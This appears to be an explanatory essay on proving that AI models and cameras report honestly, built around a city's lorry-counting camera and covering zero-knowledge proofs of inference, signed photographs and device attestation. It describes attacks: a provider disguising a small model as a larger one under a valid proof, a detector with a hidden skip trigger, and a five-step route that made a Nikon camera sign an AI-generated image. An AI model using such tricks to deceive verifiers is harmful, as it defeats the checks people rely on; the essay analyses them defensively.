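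A device can have too little memory to prove an inference, even with unlimited time. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on the 270-million-weight Gemma model, it needed 60 GB of ordinary memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. A modern phone can run a model of that size, but it has perhaps 8 to 16 GB of memory, so it could not prove the run with this software. Wang's layer-by-layer method reduces peak memory use because the prover can finish one layer before starting the next. On a server processor with 64 GB, it proved one block of a small language model in 94 seconds when each token had 128 numbers. The full block no longer fitted in memory at 256 numbers per token, and the smallest GPT-2 uses 768.

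Proofs for very small networks can fit on small devices. Xia and colleagues measured a proof of one training step for a network with 102,000 weights, which took 10.6 seconds and 0.38 GB on a single core. Many hobbyist boards have that much memory, although their slower processors would take longer. A training step involves more work than an inference, so the result is encouraging for simple sensors, but a network that small is unlikely to handle harder tasks such as detecting lorries in the rain.

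However, the camera doesn't have to produce the proof itself. *ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025), a design for devices that detect people from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, lets a nearby gateway produce proofs for weak devices. The verifier doesn't need to trust the computer that makes a proof, so the camera's owner could have a desktop PC do it overnight. The PC would need access to the images, which is fine if it belongs to the same household. But if Discord's users sent their videos to a rented proving server, the server would have access to them, which is the problem the phone check was meant to avoid.

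The city could also ask for proofs of only 50 images, chosen at random after the camera has committed to the day's images and detections. At 2.2 seconds each, the proofs would take under two minutes. If the owner had falsified a tenth of the detections, he would have only a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. But the sample could easily miss a few targeted changes. Hiding 40 lorries, each visible in ten images, requires changing only 400 of the 76,000 images, and 50 random picks would miss all of them 77% of the time.

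### What the lorry camera's proof does not cover

Inference Labs sells proofs made by a network of competing computers. In *Proof-of-Inference*, it tells customers that a successful check confirms that "No tampering occurred at any stage". That is fair if the only stages are the steps from x to y. In the lorry camera, however, light passes through a lens, a sensor and some software to produce x. The proof does not cover the lens or the sensor, and it covers the software only if the software is part of A.

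According to the same page, altered inputs produce invalid proofs, but this is true only of inputs altered after the prover has committed to them. An owner can commit to a film of an empty street from the start. To exclude this, the city needs other evidence about x, such as a signature made inside the sensor. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, more carefully describe proofs as evidence for well-defined computational statements, which an auditor must then assess against the rules.

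A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't show when its input was recorded. A nonce in the statement shows that the proof is new, but the images may still be old. A date stored with the images doesn't help if the owner can set the camera's clock. Daily commitments to the images help more because they show that the images existed by a certain day, but the images could have been taken earlier.

An owner can also choose among true results. The haulage firm could fix three cameras to the same house, run the approved model on the images from each, and report the results from whichever camera missed the most lorries. The proof covers only the run the firm submits and doesn't reveal the other two. Discord would have the same problem. If a 16-year-old has a 10% chance of passing on any one video, and the attempts are independent, he has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20. Discord can limit attempts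 that reach its servers, but he could test all 20 videos privately on his phone and submit a proof only for one that passed.

The city can reduce this freedom by registering one camera per window and requiring a commitment to every hour's images before anyone knows which hours it will check. This also prevents the owner from behaving well only when he expects a check. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests. An owner could cheat in the same way if his camera had to prove its results only on announced inspection days.

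The model in the proof can also differ from the one the city tested. Most developers train a network in floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small fractions well, and convert it to fixed-point for the proof. The results can be extremely close. Wang found that the lookup tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. But a small average change doesn't rule out different results in borderline cases. Suppose the camera counts a lorry when its score reaches 0.5. The floating-point version might give one vehicle 0.5003 and the fixed-point version 0.4998, so only the floating-point version would count it.

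An honest owner whose camera reported the floating-point count would then be unable to prove it. The simplest remedy is to run the fixed-point version all the time and test its accuracy before approving it. That seems a small burden for a lorry counter. Xia and colleagues list designing number formats that suit both models and proofs as an open problem, including whether such formats preserve accuracy.

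Errors in software can undermine a sound proof method. In the refactored version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the values of the weights and the proof would still verify, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. They describe this as a limitation of the code. To guard against such errors, FlashProve's developers wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Lean establishes that this verifier accepts only statements covered by their security theorem, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. As Help Net Security reports, Anthropic still doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match, and a person has to read the formal statements to check that they mean what they should.

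### A small model in a large model's clothes

A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not show that the committed weights are the ones the prover advertised, and Gong and colleagues found a way to exploit this. They studied language-model companies that publish an architecture but keep the weights secret.

The large language models they studied are transformers, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If all the weights that produce the correction are zero, the layer passes its input on unchanged. A company with a six-layer model can therefore append six such layers and declare a twelve-layer model. It commits to all the weights, including the zeros, but runs only the original six layers to answer customers. When a customer asks for a proof, the company fills in the values for the idle layers by copying. Every equation in the declared architecture holds, so the proof verifies.

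The company can also make a model look wider, with more numbers for each token, by duplicating every number and arranging the weights so that each copy goes through the same computation. The rescaling that transformers regularly apply doesn't interfere, because it uses the mean and standard deviation, which duplication leaves unchanged. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 3, 1, 3) both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At the end, the weights pick out one copy or average them all, so the answer is exactly the one the small model would give. An older method of marking word order, with fixed sine waves, prevents this widening but not the added layers.

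Gong and colleagues tested both tricks together on a model with six layers and 512 numbers per token, declared as one with twelve layers and 1,024 numbers. The tricks didn't change the time to answer a request. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. Nothing in the hollow model's proof reveals the tricks. It was the same size as the honest model's proof, 88.3 KB, and took almost the same time to make.

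The cryptography still holds. The proof shows that some set of weights opens the commitment and produces y, but those weights can include zeros, so it doesn't show how much work went into the answer. Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*, a faster successor to zkLLM, offers proofs as a solution for customers whose provider may secretly use a smaller model. This works if the provider committed to a genuine large model and then tries to pass off different answers, but not if it committed to a hollow model from the start.

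Inference Labs also claims that a proof guarantees that the result was not copied, looked up from a table or "calculated through other means". The relation does not guarantee this. Somebody has to work out all the intermediate values to make the proof, but the answer may have come from anywhere first. A hollow provider calculates the answer with another model and supplies the intermediate values later.

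The conference's reviewers called the motive for exaggerating a model's size weak, because customers often judge a model by its quality rather than its number of weights. A large exaggeration may be detectable, and a small one saves little. Cheating also saves money only if the company proves few of its answers. In the test, proving the hollow model cost almost five times as much as proving the small model honestly, and a proof already costs far more than an answer, so a company that proved every answer would lose money by cheating in this way. Gong and colleagues reply that even a modest saving adds up over millions of requests, and a company that proves only the occasional audited answer could keep most of it.

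A better objection is that the attack applies only to secret weights. Gong and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover models with public weights or with commitments tied to a known reference. If the verifier has the genuine weights, or trusts someone who has inspected them, the provider can no longer choose zeros. Anyone can obtain the weights of Llama 4 Maverick under Meta's licence, so an auditor can check FlashProve's commitment against them. Wang has the verifier compare the commitment with the announced identity of the model. That helps only if somebody has examined the announced model, because a company can also announce the fingerprint of a hollow one.

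ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could demand proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing the weights. The regulator would then know that the model in use was one it had approved, but whether it could also confirm that the model was as large as the company claimed would depend on what the approval had involved.

Gong and colleagues consider adding a proof that secret weights aren't all zero. This would add substantial overhead, and they expect that an attacker could find nonzero weights with the same effect. Trusted hardware could show which computation ran, but this requires trusting the chip maker.

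If the city approved the weights itself, it has a reference model, and it probably doesn't care how large the model is as long as it counts well. Secret weights would expose the city to a worse risk than a hollow model, which is at least as good in service as it was in testing. A vendor could commit to a detector with a hidden trigger, such as a symbol that makes it skip a lorry, and every false count would come with a valid proof.

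### Measurements that the device takes of itself

Some designs apply zero-knowledge proofs to measurements from the device. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) deals with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly so that a model misreads them. For example, a carefully designed pattern on the side of a lorry might make a detector identify the lorry as a van. Such inputs can change how the processor behaves while it runs the model. Processors have built-in counters for internal events, such as fetches from slower memory, and an unusual reading can reveal the attack.

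The raw readings may be sensitive, so a VERA device commits to a reading and proves that it lies within a normal range. A range proof is much simpler than a proof of the whole inference, so a small board is far more likely to be able to produce one. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images, checking took on the order of milliseconds, and the device could spread the work of proving over a batch of inferences.

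If the normal range is 40,000 to 50,000 events and the true reading is 63,000, an owner who controls the software can commit to 45,000 instead. The range proof will be valid because 45,000 is in the range, but it doesn't show where the number came from. VERA therefore suits cases where the device can be trusted and someone else is trying to fool it, as when a haulier paints his lorries to confuse a camera run by the city. If the haulier owns the camera, something outside the range proof has to tie the commitment to the real counter.

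ZK-SenseLM proves more of the process. Its radio receiver records how people disturb Wi-Fi signals in a room, and a model decides, for instance, whether somebody is present. The system proves that the fixed-point network produced the logged decision and its confidence, "given the committed window" of radio data. The proof also includes the model version and the confidence threshold below which the system must abstain, so an operator who wants more alarms can't quietly lower the threshold and still pass the check.

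Akgul and colleagues report that their system rejects attempts at tampering and replay. It also checks whether the features taken from the signal are plausible, which should catch crudely faked data. However, a genuine recording of an empty room has plausible features, and a landlord who wants to show that nobody was at home could try to commit to last week's recording as today's. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence of the data's date and origin that the landlord can't produce himself. Akgul and colleagues also cite research on generated radio signals that are physically plausible but bias what a sensor concludes, so even a receiver that nobody has tampered with may record misleading signals.

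In both designs, making the commitment closer to the physical measurement leaves fewer opportunities to falsify the data. If the device's main software makes the commitment, anyone who controls that software can choose the value. A protected part of the chip could instead read the sensor and run the model itself, as VECODI does on cheap microcontrollers. A sensor could also sign each picture before any other software handles it, as Nikon's and Apple's signed photographs are meant to show. The prover would then have to start from a signed x, so the owner of the lorry camera would have to deceive the camera itself, for example by holding a screen in front of the lens.

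## Nikon's and Apple's signed photographs

A newspaper editor who receives a picture from a stranger has much the same problem as the city with its lorry camera. She can't inspect the device, and the sender may have a reason to deceive her. People may also disbelieve honest photographers. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that he and colleagues at WITNESS, a human-rights group, began building tools for trustworthy photographs about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake.

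Several camera makers now build cameras that sign each picture. They market this feature mainly to photographers, but a signed picture could also provide the trustworthy input that a proof of inference lacks.

### What C2PA signs, and when

Most signed photographs follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a C2PA camera saves a picture, it hashes the image and puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the camera model and the time. It signs the manifest and attaches a certificate for the signing key. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry listing changes such as crops and colour corrections, so a reader can trace a published picture through each edit back to the camera.

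To check a picture, a website recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and follows the certificates up to a trusted maker. heise online's *Photo news* compares this to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. The check fails if someone changes even one pixel without adding an entry. A successful check shows that somebody with a certified key signed exactly this image. The claim that the image came through the lens rests on the camera's design.

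Most C2PA cameras sign a photo only after its data has left the sensor. According to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos*, which draws on a Fast Company article, cameras from makers such as Leica and Sony send the sensor data down an internal wire to the main processor, which adds the signature. An attacker who opened the case could feed synthetic pictures into that wire, and the processor would sign them. That is hard to do, but a Nikon camera had a flaw that could be exploited without opening the case.

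### How a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated picture

Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, in firmware version 2.00. Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw. The photographer Adam Horshack had discovered that he could get the Z6III to sign a picture taken with another camera that had no certificate.

The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one picture. The mode also accepted image data from a file that another camera had produced. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes how Horshack later used this to get a signature for a picture that no camera had taken:

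1. He generated an image of a pug flying an airliner.
2. He converted it into the format of NEF, Nikon's type of raw file, which normally holds unprocessed data from the sensor.
3. He grafted the converted data onto a "skeleton" NEF file from a second Z6III without a certificate.
4. He gave the file to the certified camera and took a picture in multiple-exposure mode.
5. The camera blended the frames and signed the result.

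Blending two frames usually means adding or averaging their values at each pixel. If the frames are added and one is completely dark, the sum is the other frame, so the mode can reproduce an inserted picture almost perfectly. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, Horshack planned to publish his converter as open-source software because it also has harmless uses, such as adding custom composition grids.

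The cryptography worked throughout. Horshack didn't steal a key, forge a certificate or find two images with the same hash. The camera had produced the file it signed, and the signature matched the file. But people took the signature to mean that the camera had photographed a pug in a cockpit, which the cryptography didn't show.

Attestation would not have exposed the problem either, because the certified camera was running firmware that Nikon had approved. To make the claim true, the firmware would have had to track which pixels came from the sensor and sign only those. Every function that blends, retouches or reprocesses a stored picture would have had to apply this rule.

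heise online thinks that few people had used the flaw to publish fakes, since hardly anyone relied on C2PA yet. It suggests that rival camera makers should check each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays a launch. That seems sensible, given that a photographer with two cameras found within days what Nikon had overlooked.

### Why some websites still accepted the pug

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Genuine pictures, such as one taken at the end of August, therefore lost their proof of origin along with the pug picture. Nikon probably had no milder option, because the signature on an inserted picture looks the same as the signature on a real one, so nobody could pick out the false ones.

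The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but it didn't remove the ones already on cameras. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so someone who wanted to keep signing false pictures could avoid connecting.

The second gap was that the available checking tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. A picture's signature still matches after the maker revokes the certificate, so a website has to look up the certificate's status separately. The C2PA software kit contained code for this, and when Horshack forced the tools to run it, they rejected his pictures. He then asked the developers of c2patool, one of these tools, to make the check standard. PetaPixel quotes him as saying that Nikon had done everything it could.

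heise online reports that Nikon also switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, and supposes that C2PA had probably not planned for a worldwide recall of certificates. Horshack's test points to a less serious fault, since the means of recall existed and the tools merely left it off.

A city with a few hundred lorry cameras could avoid the problem more easily than the public can, because all the reports go to one server, which the city can set to check the revocation list every time. The city would still need a rule for counts it had accepted before it learned of a flaw, especially if it had already closed a street because of them.

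### Signing inside the sensor

Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, in September 2026. It is an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In its security paper, Apple (2026) objects that C2PA attaches its records only after capture and that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can escape the viewer. Apple's design starts earlier:

1. In the factory, each sensor generates its own pair of keys and never releases the private one. Apple certifies the public key. It also records which sensor and which Secure Enclave, the phone's security processor, belong to the same phone.
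2. When the user selects the mode, the sensor restarts in a special state in which its own firmware cannot modify the pixels.
3. The sensor signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture, together with a timestamp that the phone obtained earlier. Only then does the operating system receive the data.
4. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.
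5. The phone requests another timestamp and stores everything as a "digital negative".
6. If the user wants a viewable picture, the phone uploads the negative to Apple's servers, which check it, process it and return an image with Apple's signature.

Horshack's attack should fail at the third step. A stored file never passes through the sensor's light-sensitive pixels, so no function elsewhere in the phone can obtain the sensor's signature for it. A replacement module on the internal wire fails too, because it doesn't have the key. Even someone who has taken over the operating system can't alter the image and keep the signature, according to Apple, though they could still delete the picture.

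The factory record guards against someone removing a genuine sensor and mounting it in other equipment. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains that Apple's servers check both signatures and reject the picture if the sensor and the security processor don't belong together. The check doesn't stop someone who attacks the sensor chip inside an otherwise complete phone, because he has both matching parts. Apple applies a further defence against this attack during processing.

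### Developing the negative on Apple's servers

A raw image needs processing before people can use it. In a typical colour sensor, each pixel measures only red, green or blue, so software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The software must also correct for the lens, adjust the range of brightness and compress the file. These steps change the data, so the sensor's signature no longer matches the picture that people see.

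Other makers sign after this processing, so a compromised phone could alter the picture first. Apple moves the processing to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers where it says nobody, including Apple, can see the data. Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), a Spanish translation of Apple's paper, describes how outsiders can examine the server software. Apple records every version in a public log that permits additions but not deletions, and makes the programs available for inspection. A phone sends its negative only to a server that can attest to running a version from the log.

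Reference Image reverses the usual roles. The phone is the verifier and asks the data centre to attest to its software, whereas the city would ask the lorry camera to attest to its own. This protects the photographer's privacy, but an editor who later receives the picture wasn't part of that exchange. She has Apple's signature and must trust Apple's signing service to sign only pictures that have passed the checks.

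Those checks include a neural network that examines whether the raw data have the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors. It gives each picture a confidence score and updates a running score for the sensor. Someone who extracted a sensor's key to sign fabricated images would also have to imitate the sensor's peculiarities consistently over many pictures. Apple keeps the network's workings private. Secrecy alone is a weak defence, as in a phone app whose reports anyone can copy, but here a cheat also has to extract a sensor's key. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers the secrecy defensible for the same reason that banks don't publish their fraud checks.

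The phones went on sale on 18 September, so outsiders have had less than three months to attack them. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), the photo verification feature was not available in China at launch, and users in the EU can develop and view reference images but not take them.

### When someone took the picture

Most cameras take the time from their own clock, which the owner can set. Apple instead uses two signed timestamps from its servers to give an interval in which the photo was taken. The phone requests a timestamp every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. The sensor signs this timestamp with the pixels, so the photo must have been taken after Apple issued it. The phone requests the second timestamp after the capture, which sets the latest possible capture time.

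If the phone received a timestamp at 14:00, took a picture at 14:07 and received the next timestamp at 14:08, the interval is eight minutes. The system also works without a connection, but less precisely. If a photographer loses the network at 9:00 on Monday and regains it at 18:00 on Thursday, the interval for every picture taken in between is three days and nine hours.

An owner can widen the interval by keeping the phone offline, but it will still contain the true time. A picture taken last August would carry an earlier timestamp from that month, whatever the owner did with it afterwards. A fresh timestamp covered by the sensor's signature therefore rules out old images, which a daily commitment to the images can't do.

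According to Engadget, if the earlier timestamp fails its check, Apple substitutes 31 March 2026, because the feature didn't exist before then; if the later one is missing, Apple uses the time when its servers developed the picture. Both substitutes are valid limits on when the picture was taken, but an interval of several months is useless for an hourly count. The city would have to reject wide intervals, so some honest owners with poor connections would lose data.

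### Revocation without naming the photographer

Photographers in dangerous places have good reason not to sign their work with a traceable key. If every picture from one phone carried the same certificate, the police could link an anonymous protest picture to holiday pictures on the photographer's public account. Apple therefore requires that an outside observer be unable to tell whether two reference images came from the same device. The sensor's signature stays in the negative, and every finished picture carries the same Apple signature.

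This makes revocation harder. Nikon could withdraw the certificates of particular cameras, but Apple can't withdraw its common signature without invalidating every reference image, so it needs another way to identify the bad ones. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying that it can revoke single photographs or all the photographs from one sensor. To do this, Apple keeps a private record connecting sensors with images. The service that holds the record has no access to the images.

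The photographer is therefore anonymous only to the public. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to this dependence on Apple's cloud. Someone who had a published picture and obtained the private record might be able to identify the sensor that took it. Even so, a photographer who trusts Apple is better off than one whose name or serial number appears in the file.

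Revocation will also help only people whose software checks for it, as Nikon's case showed. Apple controls the software on its own devices and can make the check automatic there. According to Gregory, Apple has promised that other companies' viewers will be able to show reference images. Those viewers could fail to check for revocation, as the C2PA tools did.

Apple's criticism of its rivals is fairer to some than to others. Google's Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe C2PA on the Pixel 10, which also has trusted timestamps and certificates that don't link pictures to each other or to the photographer. The phone's camera app reached Assurance Level 2, then the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. But an app can sign only after the data have left the sensor, and a compromised Android phone can sign a false image.

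### ETH Zurich's chip and the public register

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a chip that also signs inside the sensor, without going through a company's servers. As the chip captures images, video or sound, it generates a signature, which goes into a public register that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain. Anyone with the original data can later check them against the registered signature.

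PetaPixel quotes Fernando Cardes, one of the developers, saying that a forger would have to attack the chip physically, which would take so much effort that mass-producing fakes for social media would be practically impossible. The argument is good for social media, where a forger needs thousands of pictures, but weaker for a window camera, because a haulage firm needs to defeat only one chip. Felix Franke, another developer, says it hardly matters whether the people and technology that handle the data afterwards are trustworthy. He is right about changes made after capture, but somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to a real sensor. Otherwise a forger could generate a key on a laptop and register signatures made with it.

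The designs require very different amounts of work from manufacturers. A maker can add C2PA to a suitable camera through a firmware update, as Nikon did. In-sensor signing requires a new sensor with room for a key and a signing circuit, and the ETH team is still looking for ways to reduce the cost. Apple had to design such a sensor and set up key certification in the factory, a timestamp service and servers to develop the pictures. It sells enough phones to pay for this. The maker of a cheap traffic counter would more likely have to wait until it could buy a signing sensor from a supplier.

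For lorry counting, however, the ETH approach fits better than Apple's, because it covers video and doesn't send every picture to a data centre. If a raw image takes up 25 MB, 76,000 uploads a day would total 1.9 TB. A signing sensor could instead hash its images into a Merkle tree and register one signature an hour.

### When cropping breaks the signature

The lorry-counting model runs on a processed copy of the sensor's data. If the sensor delivers an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the model takes a smaller one, the camera's software first crops and shrinks the image, which changes its hash. The sensor's signature is still valid for the original but doesn't verify the smaller image, so an attacker who can't alter the signed image may still alter the one the model receives.

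If the city is allowed to see the original, it can check the signature and repeat the cropping and shrinking itself. If privacy rules this out, trusted hardware could do the processing, as Apple's servers do. The remaining option is a cryptographic proof. *PhotoProof*, a scheme from 2016, starts with a signed image and gives each edited version a short proof that its maker used only permitted edits. Anyone can check the proof, and anyone who makes a further permitted edit can extend it. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing about the parts of the picture that were cropped out.

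Resizing or cropping a photograph takes simpler arithmetic than running a neural network. To halve an image's width and height, software can replace each block of four pixels with their average, rounded down. Values of 100, 102, 104 and 111 add up to 417, so the new pixel is 104. The prover shows that 417 = 4 × 104 + 1 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 3. If the prover claimed a darker pixel of 90, the remainder would be 57 and the proof would fail. For a crop, the prover shows that each remaining pixel equals the one at the corresponding position in the original.

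Connecting these sums to the signature takes more work. The sensor signed a hash of the whole image, so the prover must also show that his hidden original has that hash. With an ordinary hash, this means proving a computation over all 2.1 million pixels, including those he cropped out.

A sensor designed with cropping in mind could make this much easier. It could divide the image into 1,296 tiles of 40 by 40 pixels, hash each tile and sign the top of a Merkle tree built from these hashes. Someone who crops along the edges of the tiles could then hand over the remaining tiles, each with 11 neighbouring hashes (352 bytes), without a zero-knowledge proof. The sensor should mix a random number into each tile's hash so that viewers can't guess the contents of plain tiles, such as a patch of black. Shrinking the image would still require a zero-knowledge proof.

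For the lorry camera, the complete statement to prove would be:

> The registered sensor signed an image x at the stated time, the approved processing turns x into x′, and the approved model gives y on x′.

The city would see y and the proof, but neither image. Producing this proof takes more computation than proving the inference alone, which is already hard for a small device. The owner would therefore probably use a separate computer and prove only a random sample of images.

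The city also has to be strict about which processing it approves. A newspaper can permit any crop because an editor will look at the result. If the city did too, the haulage firm could crop out the lane nearest its depot and supply a valid proof that it had only cropped the image. The city should fix the exact crop when it registers the camera. It needs to fix the brightness adjustment too, because the firm could also hide lorries by darkening the evening images.

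### A genuine camera pointed at a screen

All these designs protect the image from the sensor onwards. If an owner plays a film of a quiet street on a good screen in front of the lens, the sensor captures the screen's light and signs it. Each signature is valid, the timestamps are fresh and no one has altered a pixel, even though the camera recorded a screen rather than a real street.

Apple requires a reference image to show faithfully what the sensor captured, and a picture of a screen meets that requirement. But Apple also writes that users should be able to trust that the image "corresponds to the scene that was actually photographed", which many readers will take as a stronger claim. InfoQ reports that developers quickly raised the problem of photographed screens when the design appeared. Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for recaptured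 screens, although specialised camera apps have done so for some time. The part of the analysis that Apple does describe would help little, because a picture of a screen taken with a real Apple sensor should have all of that sensor's characteristics.

heise online argues that photographing a monitor is not enough to defeat a system such as C2PA, because provenance also covers who took the picture, where and when. An unknown man who publishes a picture of the US president, taken from his monitor in a German village, has little credibility, while a well-known agency photographer at the White House has a lot. This is a fair reply for press photographs. But the reply depends on the photographer's reputation, which Apple's design deliberately leaves out of the picture. It also doesn't help the city, which already knows who owns the camera and where it hangs, and distrusts him because of both.

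According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's cameras record information that lets its service verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. The feature works only for still pictures. Photographers pay $24.99 a year for the signing licence, and the basic plan for verification reports costs another $7.99 a month for 30 credits. Sony says in a footnote that a report does not verify whether claims about what the photo shows are true.

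A camera can estimate depth by comparing the views through two sides of its lens, as many autofocus systems do. An object's image shifts between the two views by roughly f × b / Z, where f is the focal length, b the separation between the viewpoints and Z the distance to the object. In a small window camera with f = 4 mm and b = 1 mm, the image of a screen 50 cm away shifts by 8 thousandths of a millimetre. The image of a lorry 6 m away shifts by about 0.7 thousandths, and that of a house 20 m away by 0.2 thousandths. If the pixels are 2 thousandths of a millimetre wide, the screen stands out clearly, but the lorry and the house are hard to tell apart by depth.

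A depth check in such a camera would therefore catch a tablet propped against the lens. An owner could defeat the check with an added lens that makes a nearby screen appear much farther away, as the lenses in virtual-reality headsets do. The camera would then measure about the same depth for the flat film as for the real street. Sony's cameras have larger lenses and can measure depth more finely, so they should be harder to fool this way, especially when the subject is close.

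Even with a perfect depth check, the owner could stage a scene in the real street, and the sensor would sign it correctly. With Apple's design, he wouldn't need to stage anything. He could submit genuine pictures of an empty street from his cousin's phone in another town, because the public signature shows that some iPhone took the picture, but not which one, and the system doesn't rely on location data. A traffic camera needs a key that the city has registered to one particular window, a link that Apple deliberately removed.

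The city could also test the scene by sending a marked van down the street at an unannounced time and then asking for the signed images from that hour. The van works like a nonce, since an owner who plays an old film can't know in advance when to include it. To fool the city, he would have to watch the street and add the van to his film as it passed, before the sensor signed the next image.

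## VECODI: tying a sensor reading to a model's output on a microcontroller

A signed image gives the city a trustworthy x, but the city also needs to know that the approved model turned x into the reported count. A cheap camera can't compute a zero-knowledge proof of that. Attestation is much easier for the camera, but it covers only the camera's stored software, not what the camera then computes.

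VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues released in June 2026, is designed to tie a sensor reading to a model's output on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips that run sensors and household appliances. The chip reads the sensor, runs the model and signs the result in a way that links all three steps.

### From attestation to proof of execution

Suppose the lorry camera attests to its software every hour. Malware could run a false counting program from 9:00 to 9:59 and copy the approved program back before the 10:00 check, and every hash would match. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes this weakness and two others. The approved software may never run, and if it does, other software can change its output. An older system, SMART, attested to a program and then started it, but couldn't detect whether malware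 stopped the program before it finished.

A proof of execution reverses SMART's order. The device runs the function first and then attests to the code and its output together:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge and names the function to run.
2. The device runs the function from its first instruction to its last.
3. A protected component signs the function's code, its output and the challenge.
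4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the code with the version it expected.

If the check succeeds, the verifier knows that this function ran to completion after the challenge went out, and that it produced this output.

The device has to keep other software from interfering until the protected component has signed. Otherwise malware could run a false function, copy the genuine one over it and then ask for the signature. APEX, a design by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, adds a circuit that monitors the processor and controls a one-bit flag. No software can change this flag, according to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024). The flag becomes 1 when the function starts and drops to 0 if anything interrupts the function, or if other software alters the code, the output or the challenge before signing. The signature covers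 the flag, so the verifier can reject any run that ended with a 0. An automated checker took about three minutes to confirm that the circuit follows these rules.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used the design to build a fire sensor that "cannot lie" about its readings, even if malware controls the rest of its software. Computing the proof took up to 0.9 seconds on an 8 MHz chip. But a manufacturer would have to add the circuit to its chips, and these chips can address only 64 KB of memory, less than VECODI's test model takes up. VECODI instead uses a security feature of chips already on sale.

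### Why the model doesn't fit in the secure world

TrustZone-M is a feature that the chip designer Arm offers for its small Cortex-M processors. It divides a chip into a secure world and a normal world. Software in the normal world can't read or change secure memory, and it can call secure software only through fixed entry points. The processor keeps a list of which memory belongs to which world, and secure software can change parts of that list while the device is running.

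The secure world usually holds a few small programs and the device's keys, while the operating system and applications run in the normal world. Kiri and colleagues used a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board from STMicroelectronics with a 110 MHz processor, 512 KB of flash storage and 256 KB of working memory, of which only 64 KB belongs to the secure world. Their model, a small version of the image classifier ResNet, takes up 76.375 KB, so it doesn't fit in the secure world's memory, even without the image and the intermediate results.

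VECODI considers three simpler designs before presenting its own. The first runs everything in the normal world, which is fast but lets malware copy the model, steal the signing key and sign any count. The second runs everything in the secure world. This needs too much memory and puts a large neural-network library next to the device's keys, which a single bug in the library could expose. The secure software would also have to change with every new sensor or model.

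The third design splits the model, running the layers most valuable to a thief inside the secure world and the rest outside it. This saves memory, but the secure world still needs inference code, and switching between the worlds takes time. Several earlier systems split models this way to protect trade secrets. Kiri and colleagues compared VECODI with four earlier TrustZone systems and concluded that none of the four lets a verifier detect a forged result.

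### A third environment between the two worlds

VECODI runs the model in the normal world's memory, but the secure world temporarily takes control of that memory. Kiri and colleagues call the resulting environment Shangri-La. Before the first run, the secure world hashes the inference code and the model and compares the hash with the one recorded when the device was set up. It then marks their memory as secure, so that other software can't alter them, and decrypts the private part of the model. Each run follows these steps:

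1. The secure world checks that the request carries a valid signature and that the provider has authorised another run.
2. It disables interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one program to run another.
3. It marks the function's memory as non-secure and starts the function.
4. When the function finishes, the secure world wipes its temporary data, marks the memory as secure again and re-enables interrupts.
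5. If the requester asked for a proof, the secure world signs the result.

The third step leaves the memory unprotected while the function runs, but no other program can run during that time, because the chip has only one processor core and interrupts are disabled. The function also runs without the secure world's privileges, so a bug in it can't expose the signing key.

Many chips also have a separate unit that can change memory by copying data without involving the processor, and malware could set up such a transfer beforehand. Kiri and colleagues assume that the device has a controller that can block these transfers. The controller would have to keep blocking them during the third step, when the function's memory counts as non-secure, but this isn't explicit in the published steps. APEX handles the problem more directly, by setting its flag to 0 if a transfer is active while the function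 runs.

Disabling interrupts also stops the device from doing anything else during a run, which takes 1.16 seconds on the board used. That is harmless in a lorry counter, but a car at 50 km/h travels 16 metres in that time. A vehicle that has to brake for pedestrians would need a much faster chip or a way to handle urgent tasks during the run.

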